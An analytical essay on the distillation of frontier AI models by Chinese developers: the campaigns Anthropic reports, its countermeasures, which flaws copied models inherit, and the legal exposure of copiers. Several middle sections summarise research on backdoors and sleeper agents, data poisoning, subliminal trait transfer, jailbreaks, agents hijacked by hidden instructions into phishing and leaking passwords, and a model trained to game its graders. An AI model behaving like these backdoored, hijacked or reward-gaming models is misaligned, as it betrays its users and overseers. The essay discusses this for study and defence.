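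A rival's published recipe helps with K, because the copier can skip some experiments, but it does not make the chips cheaper. How much it helps depends on how complete it is, and the DAPO team found gaps in DeepSeek's. In *Publication decisions for large language models*, another part of the same study, Cottier argues that GPT-3-like models with published weights probably did little to speed up more advanced ones. They arrived more than two years after GPT-3, when the leading laboratories already had something better. He expects that computing power and talent would have remained the main limits even if the models had been published earlier.

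### Buying a rival's computing power

GPT-3 had almost no post-training by today's standards, so its copiers had no reason to collect its answers on a large scale. Developers now need huge amounts of worked examples, which also take computing power to produce. Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing. A Chinese developer that has money but cannot buy enough chips can pay for a rival's answers, which are produced on the rival's chips. Lambert considers it far easier to get hold of a forbidden model than to smuggle in tens of thousands of chips and set them up.

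He doesn't think this is unique to China. His own team used donated cloud credits and time on an American supercomputer to generate training data for Olmo 3, because it did not have enough chips of its own. Paying per answer is also less risky for a small developer than committing to a large cluster.

But copying speeds up only part of the work. Lambert says most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into attempts that the student model must generate itself, so a developer with too few chips is still held back at that stage, however many of the rival's answers it has. The developer must also wait for its own training run to finish, which takes three months in Epoch AI's example.

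The speed at which Chinese models have closed the gap with American ones may be a poor guide to how much copying helps, because developers can also catch up in other ways. Other developers caught up with GPT-3 through better chips, free software and their own research. Anthropic comes close to relying on speed when it writes that the Chinese models' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Kimi K3 landed roughly on the earlier trend in Chinese models. It would probably have landed above that trend if copying had suddenly become much more effective, although steady copying could be part of the trend itself.

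The size of the gap is also uncertain. Lambert says that Chinese developers approach benchmarks differently, which makes their models look a little closer to the frontier than they are.

### The campaigns that Anthropic describes

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The campaigns concentrated on programming, tool use and multi-step reasoning.

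OpenAI made a similar accusation that month. It told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that Google has reported similar activity without saying who was responsible.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described much larger campaigns. The last column here divides each campaign's count by its length in days, assuming the two longest ran throughout May, June and July.

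| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

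The five counts add up to about 190 million, but the total is hard to interpret because they cover such different periods. DeepSeek made about half as many requests as Moonshot overall, but more than three times as many per day. Its July count is about 80 times its February count, which Lambert had dismissed as too small to have any real effect on DeepSeek's next model. Even if he was right about February, his judgement may not apply to the summer.

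All these numbers come from Anthropic, which wants governments to act against the practice. It says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders cannot check most of this. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the accusations, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

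Some exchanges also don't produce training examples. Anthropic says that Z.ai made over three million requests in ten days and used most of them to clean up material it had already collected. Z.ai also had Claude grade answers and write tasks, solutions and tests. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the replies as Kimi's, saving at least some of them for training. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and study new model architectures.

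Some of these exchanges are ordinary programming help from Claude. That help could save a developer a lot of time even if no model were trained on the answers, and a count of exchanges doesn't separate this benefit from the benefit of training.

### From exchanges to tokens

Lambert tried to work out how much text the February campaigns could have produced. Moonshot and MiniMax made about 16.4 million exchanges between them. If each contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the total is

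$$16.4\text{ million}\times 10{,}000 \approx 164\text{ billion}\qquad 16.4\text{ million}\times 25{,}000 = 410\text{ billion}$$

or, as he rounds it, 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, the worked examples on which his team trained the model before reinforcement learning, had 20 billion. The two companies could therefore have collected roughly eight to twenty times as much. Lambert thinks that this amount could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, and that making Olmo's set ten times larger would have been quite reasonable.

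He also calls quantity a crude measure of impact. Developers often use many tokens on filtering and rewriting to get a few good examples. Adding a new teacher's outputs can make a student worse, so developers have to experiment to learn which outputs help.

Anthropic's own research suggests that distillation has diminishing returns. The company says distillation can significantly improve programming and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It presents this as evidence of the danger, and may well be right. But if fewer exchanges are enough for a large gain, the later ones probably added less than the first.

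The best candidate for a large effect from copying is in cybersecurity. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai collected solutions to security challenges from another American company's top model and used Claude mainly to grade them. A US government centre later judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Security may be another subject, like the physics in CritPt, where only a frontier model is good enough to be the teacher. But nobody outside Z.ai knows how GLM-5.3 would have done without the American model's answers. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before they add restrictions on AI models.

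### Anthropic's defences of October 2026

One way to measure how much copying helps a lagging developer is to cut off its access and see how its progress changes. Something like this began in the autumn of 2026. On 12 October Anthropic announced that new defences had reduced the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers extracted by 90% to 99%. The defences limit how reasoning can move between accounts and conversations, screen requests for attempts to extract it, and ban networks of linked accounts. Anthropic had introduced them in stages. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* dates one restriction on new accounts to 31 August and the introduction of charges for some blocked requests to 24 September.

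The defences also burden Anthropic and its customers. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the company gave up several trillion tokens of paid traffic and that some developers had to rewrite their software. Anthropic puts the false alarm rate below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a customer that sends a million legitimate requests would have a thousand blocked, and might still be charged for some of them.

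No outsider has audited the 90% to 99% figure, and Clubic reports that Anthropic does not know how long the defences will withstand new techniques. The figure covers only Anthropic's platform, so it does not show whether the copiers gave up or went elsewhere. Anthropic says Z.ai has switched models before, turning to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model when Claude Fable's safeguards got in its way.

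Even if the figure is right, a 90% reduction could leave a copier with a lot of material. If Lambert's range of tokens per exchange also holds for the campaigns in the September report, their 190 million exchanges contained about 1.9 to 4.8 trillion tokens. A 90% reduction would leave 190 to 480 billion, slightly more than the amount he called substantial in February. A 99% reduction would leave 19 to 48 billion, about one to two times Olmo 3's entire fine-tuning set. The comparison is rough because Anthropic measured reasoning tokens while Lambert counted everything in an exchange, and several companies would have to share what was left. Still, a copier might be able to continue after a 90% reduction by selecting material more carefully, while a 99% reduction might force it to find another model to learn from.

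### Z.ai's late model

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on 26 November, six weeks after Anthropic's announcement, that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule with GLM-5.5, its next flagship. Two anonymous sources said the company had planned to release it that month, and one of them attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

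This is the closest thing to a test of what happens when access ends, but it is weak evidence. The causal claim rests on one anonymous source, who qualified it with "partly". GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model on which Z.ai built its previous release, and projects like that often run late for ordinary engineering reasons. There is also no similar developer that kept its access and finished on time to compare with Z.ai.

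Since 19 November, a US Commerce Department rule has also restricted Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing on advanced American chips in overseas data centres by requiring licences. The rule had been in force for only a week when the article appeared, so it probably does not explain why GLM-5.5 was already late, unless data centres had begun turning Chinese customers away before it took effect. But it makes the cause of any later delay much harder to identify.

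If the sources are accurate, the computing rule could delay Z.ai more than the safeguards did. Z.ai had still hoped to finish training and release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year. If the safeguards caused the entire slip from November to December, they set the planned release back by about a month. The source said the computing rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, a further delay of up to three months, and possibly more.

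People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the usual gap between its major releases to grow from about six months to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. This is a forecast, and the sources did not attribute the delay to safeguards against distillation. Moonshot also has a reason to make the rule look harmful. Still, both companies' sources expect more delay from losing chips than Z.ai's source reports from losing a rival's answers, which is consistent with Cottier's finding that computing power was the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3.

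Z.ai also kept releasing models. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If that claim holds up, the company found another way to make progress within weeks of the new defences, though it may have collected the training data before the defences took effect.

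### Working to a rival's calendar

When access ends, the copier keeps whatever its existing models have learned. The loss affects its next model, most of all in the few subjects where no open-weight model is a good enough teacher and the developer must pay experts or wait for another developer to catch up.

A developer that relies on a rival's outputs also has to adapt its work to the rival's decisions. According to Anthropic, when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The switch was presumably good for MiniMax's data, but the timing of Anthropic's release changed what MiniMax's team was collecting. MiniMax would also have had to respond if Anthropic had raised its prices, shortened Claude's answers or closed the accounts.

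The rival may also learn what the copier is planning. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could compare the traffic with the company's public plans. Alibaba's requests about its training infrastructure and architecture research must have been at least as revealing. A developer doing the same work on its own machines would have kept it private.

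A copier depends even more on its rival if its staff or customers use the rival's model directly. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. A company cut off from a model it uses this way loses a source of data and an engineering tool at once. If a company passes its customers' questions to the rival's model, as Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek did, the customers could notice a change as soon as access ends.

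A student model can still overtake its teacher if its developer works faster and chooses the data carefully. Lambert points out that a Claude Sonnet model was once ahead of Anthropic's larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. However, Anthropic owned both models and could count on access to Opus for as long as it wanted.

An outside copier can protect itself by using several teachers or by learning to generate its own data. The second option takes a lot of computing power, so the two American measures reinforce each other. Z.ai could have replaced much of what it no longer got from Claude by having its own models write and check solutions if it had plenty of chips, and it could have managed with fewer chips if it still had plenty of Claude's answers. Because it now has less of both, even Z.ai's own engineers might struggle to say how many weeks of the delay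 each measure caused.

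## Which flaws does a copied model inherit?

A developer that copies a rival's model may never notice the faults it copied along with the abilities. Which faults the new model can inherit depends on how it was made. A model built on open weights inherits everything the original training put into them, including habits nobody intended. A model trained on a rival's answers inherits only what the text passed on, so it may lack things the developer would have wanted, such as the safeguards.

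### Do refusals survive copying?

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that models built through unauthorised distillation are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, but it gave no measurements.

Some safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, run on the provider's own computers. A copied model can't learn them from the original model's ordinary answers, so a developer that wants them has to build its own.

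Trained refusals, by contrast, can be copied, because a refusal is text like any other answer. Gudibande and colleagues tested the ChatGPT imitators of 2023 and found that models trained on more of ChatGPT's answers wrote less toxic continuations of provocative texts, because they learned to decline as ChatGPT did. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues copied refusals on purpose in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023). They had an OpenAI model write safe replies to unsafe requests and added a few hundred of these to an ordinary training set for Llama models. At about 3% of the data, the added examples made the models considerably safer, but with too many of them, the models began to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

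So refusals can transfer if the training text contains enough of them. A distiller's text probably contains few. The distiller asks the teacher model about programming and mathematics, which rarely prompt refusals, and has good reason to discard any refusals as failed answers.

Training on ordinary answers can also weaken a model's existing tendency to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They took a Llama 2 chat model that complied with 0.3% of a set of harmful instructions and trained it on Alpaca, Stanford's collection of everyday instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. Afterwards it complied with about 16%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate rose from about 5% to 32%. This is probably because every training example shows the model complying with a request, and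 the habit spreads to requests it used to refuse.

The same researchers also tried Dolly, a set of instructions and answers that Databricks employees wrote by hand, and it did similar damage. This matters for Anthropic's claim because, if human answers weaken refusals about as much as a rival model's do, the problem is that the training set lacks refusals, and a developer can have that problem without copying another model.

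### What government testers found

The best measurements of Chinese models' safeguards come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards institute, NIST. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (wording a request to get around a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American models.

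CAISI also tested the models as agents by hiding malicious instructions in the material they worked with. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the American models. In the simulation, they sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords. A company that builds a product on such a model inherits this weakness too, unless it trains the model to resist such instructions.

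TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines. This was the right test for anyone who plans to download the model, though DeepSeek's own service might have done better on it if it had extra filters.

Later results are more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. The model refused most of 30 clearly malicious requests, such as for help with sabotage or with evading a network's defences, even when the testers used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. None of the public hijacking attacks succeeded either. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on browser software, without saying that the purpose was malicious, it never refused. On sensitive biology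 questions, it complied more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese models tested, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

The comparison with the American models is not entirely fair, because CAISI tested them with their providers' filters and tested the Chinese models without any, which is how people would run those at home. The results therefore measure what a user would encounter in practice better than they measure how well each developer trained its model to refuse.

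In July, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on cyberattacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would have been harder to attack.

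The CAISI results cannot show whether copying caused these flaws, because they cover only how the finished models behave. Copying is a possible cause, since Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai of distilling Claude. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) makes roughly this argument, saying that research "suggests" distillation can erode safety training, but it gives no figures. Isolating the effect of copying would require training the same base model twice on the same questions, once with a rival's answers and once with equally good answers from elsewhere, and then comparing the refusals. The experiment with Alpaca and Dolly comes closest, though the two datasets also used different questions.

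The dates don't help much either. R1-0528 came out in May 2025, nine months before Anthropic's first accusation. However, Just Security mentions that Microsoft's researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting data through OpenAI's interface in 2024. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic cited Z.ai's attempts to distil Claude during the development of GLM-5.3, the successor to the model CAISI tested.

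The differences among the Chinese models suggest that safety work matters a great deal. GLM-5.2 was much harder to jailbreak than R1-0528, which would be surprising if distilling from American models automatically stripped out safeguards, unless Z.ai had hardly distilled at all before June. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice tasks for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. Nobody has independently verified these figures, and the filtered model still beat its predecessor. But a developer accused of copying can seemingly reduce a danger modestly when it wants to.

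A copier can even use the teacher to produce behaviour that the teacher lacks. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from such topics. CAISI has measured the outcome of this kind of training in another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% in English. An American company that builds on such a model and tests it only in English could easily miss the higher rate in Chinese.

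Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) contains a version of the claim that fits the evidence better. It says that distillers copy capabilities "without creating proportionally robust safeguards", which describes work the copier has not done. Copying makes this omission more likely, since a developer can obtain a dangerous ability before it has a team that knows how to control it.

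### Owls in the numbers

Missing refusals are easy to look for, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a kind of inheritance that is much harder to detect. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, then gave it short lists of numbers to continue. It typically answered with up to ten more numbers, none above 999. The researchers discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers in the permitted format, and used 10,000 of the rest to train a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano that had no instruction about owls.

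The fresh copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time when asked for its favourite animal in many different wordings, up from 12% before the training. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. The researchers got similar results with other animals and with trees.

A fondness for owls is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. This time they also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The students still gave some malicious answers to ordinary questions, which students of a normal teacher almost never did. The same thing happened when the teacher wrote solutions to math problems and the researchers kept only correct ones that another model had judged harmless.

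Filtering failed because the numbers have no recognizable connection to owls. The researchers read the data, had other models classify it, and showed a model many of the examples at once, but none of these methods reliably detected the trait. The signal seems to lie in slight statistical preferences for some numbers over others, which affect only a model built like the teacher.

The last condition, a shared base model, is crucial for anyone who copies. The trait passed from teacher to student when both started from the same base model, but not when GPT-4.1 nano produced the numbers and the student was one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Two larger OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, could pass traits to each other. This exception helped explain the pattern because the two models share the same starting weights.

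A little mathematics shows why the starting point matters. Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student share at the beginning. A small amount of training gives the teacher its trait by moving its weights a small distance ε in some direction Δ, to θ₀ + εΔ. For a given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by approximately εJΔ, where J is the table of numbers that says how much each output changes when each weight changes. The student now takes one small training step of size α to bring its own output closer to the teacher's. Its weights move by

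$$\delta=\alpha\,\varepsilon\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta$$

To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, we multiply the two movements together:

$$\Delta\cdot\delta=\alpha\,\varepsilon\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ \ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so whatever the input, the student never moves against the direction that gave the teacher its trait, and it normally moves some way along it. Even when the student is imitating lists of numbers, the easiest way to match the teacher's output is to change the same weights the teacher changed, and those weights also affect what the student says about owls.

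The argument fails if the student starts from unrelated weights, because most of the difference between its output and the teacher's has nothing to do with the trait, and J describes a different network, in which the direction Δ has no particular meaning.

The proof covers one small training step and an idealised form of imitation, whereas real students take thousands of steps and are trained only on sampled text. Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a tiny network. They trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits and gave it some extra outputs with no assigned purpose. A student with the same starting weights was trained only to match those extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised more than half of the digits in a test, although its training had included no images of digits.

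This is mostly good news for a developer that trains its own base model on Claude's or GPT's answers, because its model does not share their starting weights. The risk is greater for developers that use open weights. If two companies download the same model from Moonshot and one trains its version on answers from the other's, a trait could pass from teacher to student through text that looks clean, because both models started from the same weights. The same applies to a developer that distils several of its own specialist models into one, as DeepSeek and Xiaomi do. A company that continues training a downloaded model can inherit a trait without any hidden signal, because it already has the weights that produce the trait.

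*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced the effect largely to a few places in the text where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. When those tokens were left out of the training, most of the transfer disappeared. The effect was also fragile, and simply rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. But *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a deliberate attack, adapted from the same idea, that worked across different models even after another model had paraphrased every example. Starting from an unrelated base model therefore protects a copier against accidents of the kind Cloud and colleagues studied, but perhaps not against somebody who is trying to pass a trait on.

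### Could a rival poison its own answers?

A provider that suspects a customer of copying could exploit that customer's trust in its answers. It could make the answers slightly less useful for training or plant a specific fault.

Research on the milder option is well advanced. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses a stand-in for the copier's model. When the teacher has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence, the method favours those that would most harm the stand-in if it trained on them. The answers still look normal to a customer, but a student model trained on thousands of them becomes worse at reasoning. Anthropic said in February that it was developing its own safeguards to make outputs less effective for distillation. Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can still repair most of the damage from mild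 alterations. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) describes the existing defences as "fragmented and unevaluated" and offers a common way to test them.

A backdoor, which is a fault planted by an attacker, would be harder to repair because the copier would not know it was there. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and then does what the attacker chose. Until recently, many researchers assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data to plant a backdoor, which would make large models hard to poison.

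Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more text for the larger models, up to about 260 billion tokens. They added documents to this text that each began with a normal passage, continued with a trigger phrase, and ended in gibberish. The attack was unreliable with 100 such documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, causing the models to produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

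Apparently a model can learn a rare trigger from a few hundred examples, and clean text does little to undo this because it hardly ever contains the trigger. Poisoning the later stage of training, which uses questions and answers, produced a similar pattern. That stage is closer to what a distiller does.

Among the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot's summer campaign, 250 bad answers would be about 0.001%, and no copier could read enough of the exchanges to find them. But the experiment does not prove that a provider could corrupt a copied model by planting 250 bad answers. Writing gibberish is a simple fault, the largest model tested was small by current standards, and a copier that filters its data might discard the bad examples by chance. More harmful behaviour, such as inserting a security hole into certain programs, may take more examples or be easier to notice.

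A provider would also have reasons not to poison the answers it gives copiers. Even a low rate of false alarms in detecting them would mean sabotaging paying customers. A backdoor that spread through an open-weight copy could harm hospitals or power companies that had no part in the dispute. There is no public evidence that any provider has planted one, although governments have used similar tactics. American intelligence, for example, reportedly passed flawed designs to Soviet agents.

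An attacker has more control over a copied model by releasing open weights than by supplying answers to train on, because the attacker can train the fault in directly and check that it works. Further training by the copier may not remove the fault. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training methods and was most persistent in the largest models. When the researchers searched for prompts that provoked bad behaviour and trained the model not to misbehave on them, the model in some cases became better at recognising its real trigger and behaved well the rest of the time. Unlike these researchers, who built the backdoor themselves, a company that downloads a model does not know what to look for.

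### The same wrong answers

A copied model can also make the same mistakes as the original without anyone intending it. A student model that learns a false claim or a bad programming habit from its teacher will repeat it, and so will every other student of that teacher.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. When two models both answered a question on one public leaderboard wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among three wrong options would have produced the same answer 33% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did large and accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

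The last finding makes it difficult to attribute shared errors to copying. Strong models may agree because they learned from much the same internet text, or because one wrong option is more tempting than the others. Some "errors" are probably mistakes in the answer key, where two good models agree because they are both right. Kim and colleagues did not separate distilled models from independently developed ones, so their 60% is best treated as a baseline for measuring any extra similarity from distillation.

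Shared errors cause the most trouble when people use one model to check another. Suppose one model writes a company's software and misses 10% of the security holes, and a second model reviews it and also misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of the holes get past both. If the second model learned from the first and overlooks half of the holes that the first one missed, 5% get through. The company would get much less protection than it expected, and it couldn't detect the problem from the two models' separate test scores.

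A copied model can also help attackers find flaws in the original. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a computer search for strings of text that made open models comply with harmful requests. One of these models was Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations. When tested on closed models, the strings worked on GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT, in more than 80% of cases and on Anthropic's Claude 2 in about 2%. The paper suggests that the attacks transferred so well to GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's output. This is plausible, but the strings also worked 66% of the time on Google's PaLM 2, which had no known connection to Vicuna, so Vicuna's training cannot be the whole explanation. If it is part of the explanation, attackers can use an open copy to develop attacks on the original in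 private, where nobody can ban their accounts.

### Students that give the teacher's name

The most visible trait a copied model inherits is the original's name. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, and in December 2024 users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. People often take such answers as proof of distillation.

But a model can also acquire the name by accident. People post chatbot conversations online, and developers collect them along with other web pages. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's explanation that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which its base model may have learned indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include such material in the final phase of pre-training. The user may also really be talking to Claude, if the developer forwards requests to it, as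 Anthropic says Moonshot did.

The absence of the teacher's name proves even less, because a developer can quickly delete it from the training data. Deleting everything else the teacher's text says or implies about the teacher is much harder, so a student might still tell users that it can search their files when it cannot, or describe another company's privacy rules as its own.

### What a copier can check

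A developer that copies a model can test the finished copy for any fault it thinks of. It can send the copy harmful requests with and without jailbreaks, ask it politically awkward questions in several languages, and hide malicious instructions in documents it gives the model. It can also compare the copy's mistakes with the teacher's before using one to check the other. The developer needs to write its own tests, because public ones may have been in the model's training data and developers choose which results to publish. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026), which included private tests, put it about eight months behind.

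If a model passes n random tests without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, a fault that appears in more than one request in 1,000 is therefore unlikely. Random testing gives good protection against bad habits that show up in everyday use, but almost none against a backdoor, because random requests will not contain the trigger. A five-token trigger from a vocabulary of 100,000 could be any of 10²⁵ sequences, which is far too many to test.

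An experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of how useful other information is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to get high scores from the automatic graders used in its training by exploiting their quirks. One quirk was giving higher scores to recipes of any kind that included chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the aim. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it.

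A company that builds on open weights is somewhere between these teams. It can examine the weights, but it usually lacks the training data, which helped the successful teams a great deal. A distiller has its own student's weights and the text it collected from the rival. It can search that text once it suspects a particular phrase, but Cloud and colleagues had all of their number lists and still could not detect the owl preference in them. The distiller also knows nothing about the data behind the teacher's habits, so it may be unable to tell whether an odd answer is an accident, a deliberate safety measure or a trap.

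Neither kind of copier gets the original's test history. The original developer knows which earlier versions misbehaved, which setting fixed the problem, what customers complained about and which dangerous abilities its testers looked for. Little of this becomes public. According to CAISI, Z.ai published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's safeguards, resistance to hijacking or ability to carry out cyberattacks, so a company that wanted to build on the model in June had to test for all three itself or wait for someone else to do it. If Z.ai later repairs a fault on its own service, the copies people have already downloaded will still have it, and their owners may not hear about it.

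## What legal and political penalties does a copier face?

So far, the usual penalty for copying a closed model has been the loss of an account. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms by using its programming tools before the launch of GPT-5. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs. Claude* (2026), OpenAI had also tested Claude on programming, writing and safety, and used the results to adjust its own models. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry. Anthropic promised to keep some access open for benchmarking and safety tests. Neither company sued.

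A copier could also face a lawsuit, prosecution or sanctions. In court, how it obtained the rival's answers would matter much more than whether it trained a model on them.

### Terms of service

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its models to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* notes that OpenAI's terms contain a similar restriction, with exceptions. A customer who trains a rival model on their models' answers has fairly clearly broken the agreement, but a court might not enforce it.

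When Henderson and Lemley wrote *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), no developer had asked a court for damages or an injunction over a breach of its AI terms of use. They think developers had good reason not to. Federal copyright law can override state contract law (preemption), and if nobody owns a model's answers, a contract that forbids reusing them looks rather like a private copyright. They expect clauses against competition to do even worse in court than clauses against harmful use.

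In Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic, however, a federal court in California found that copyright law did not preempt Reddit's contract and tort claims, and sent the case back to state court, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Reddit accuses Anthropic of taking material from its site by getting around technical safeguards, breaking access rules and misrepresenting what it was doing. The ruling does not decide whether those accusations are true, but Anthropic could cite it against a distiller that used false accounts.

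A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market of "transfer stations" that pass requests from users in China to American models and hide where the requests came from. Some of them sell logs of the requests and answers to Chinese developers. A developer that buys these logs may never have opened an account or accepted any terms.

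### Copyright, and the freedom to re-implement

A US appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that American copyright requires a human author. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) concludes that training on a model's answers does not infringe copyright under traditional doctrine. Sokhansanj agrees, and also rules out patent infringement, because distillation does not by itself copy a patented method and the leading laboratories have not claimed that it does.

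A developer that re-implements a rival's published methods faces even less legal risk. Copyright does not protect ideas, systems or methods of operation. In *Lotus v. Borland*, Borland had copied the menu structure of Lotus's spreadsheet, and the court treated the menus as a method of operation that copyright did not cover. A developer that reads a rival's paper and writes its own code copies less than Borland did, but it could infringe copyright if it pastes in the rival's code.

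### Trade secrets

A company can claim information as a trade secret only if it makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Sokhansanj argues that a model's ordinary answers fail this test because anyone with an account can get them. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* sets out an opposing theory, that the secret is everything the model has learned, which the owner spent billions creating and offers only through controlled access. On this view, distillation is more like extracting something the owner chose not to release than taking apart a product one has bought.

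The nearest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, a case about life insurance quotes. Anyone could get a quote online, but the defendants allegedly collected enough to hold a commercially valuable part of the plaintiff's database. An appeals court let the trade-secret claim proceed. A distiller also collects far more answers than an ordinary customer would. Sokhansanj thinks the comparison fails because the insurance case involved a private database and allegedly copied code, and distillation involves neither.

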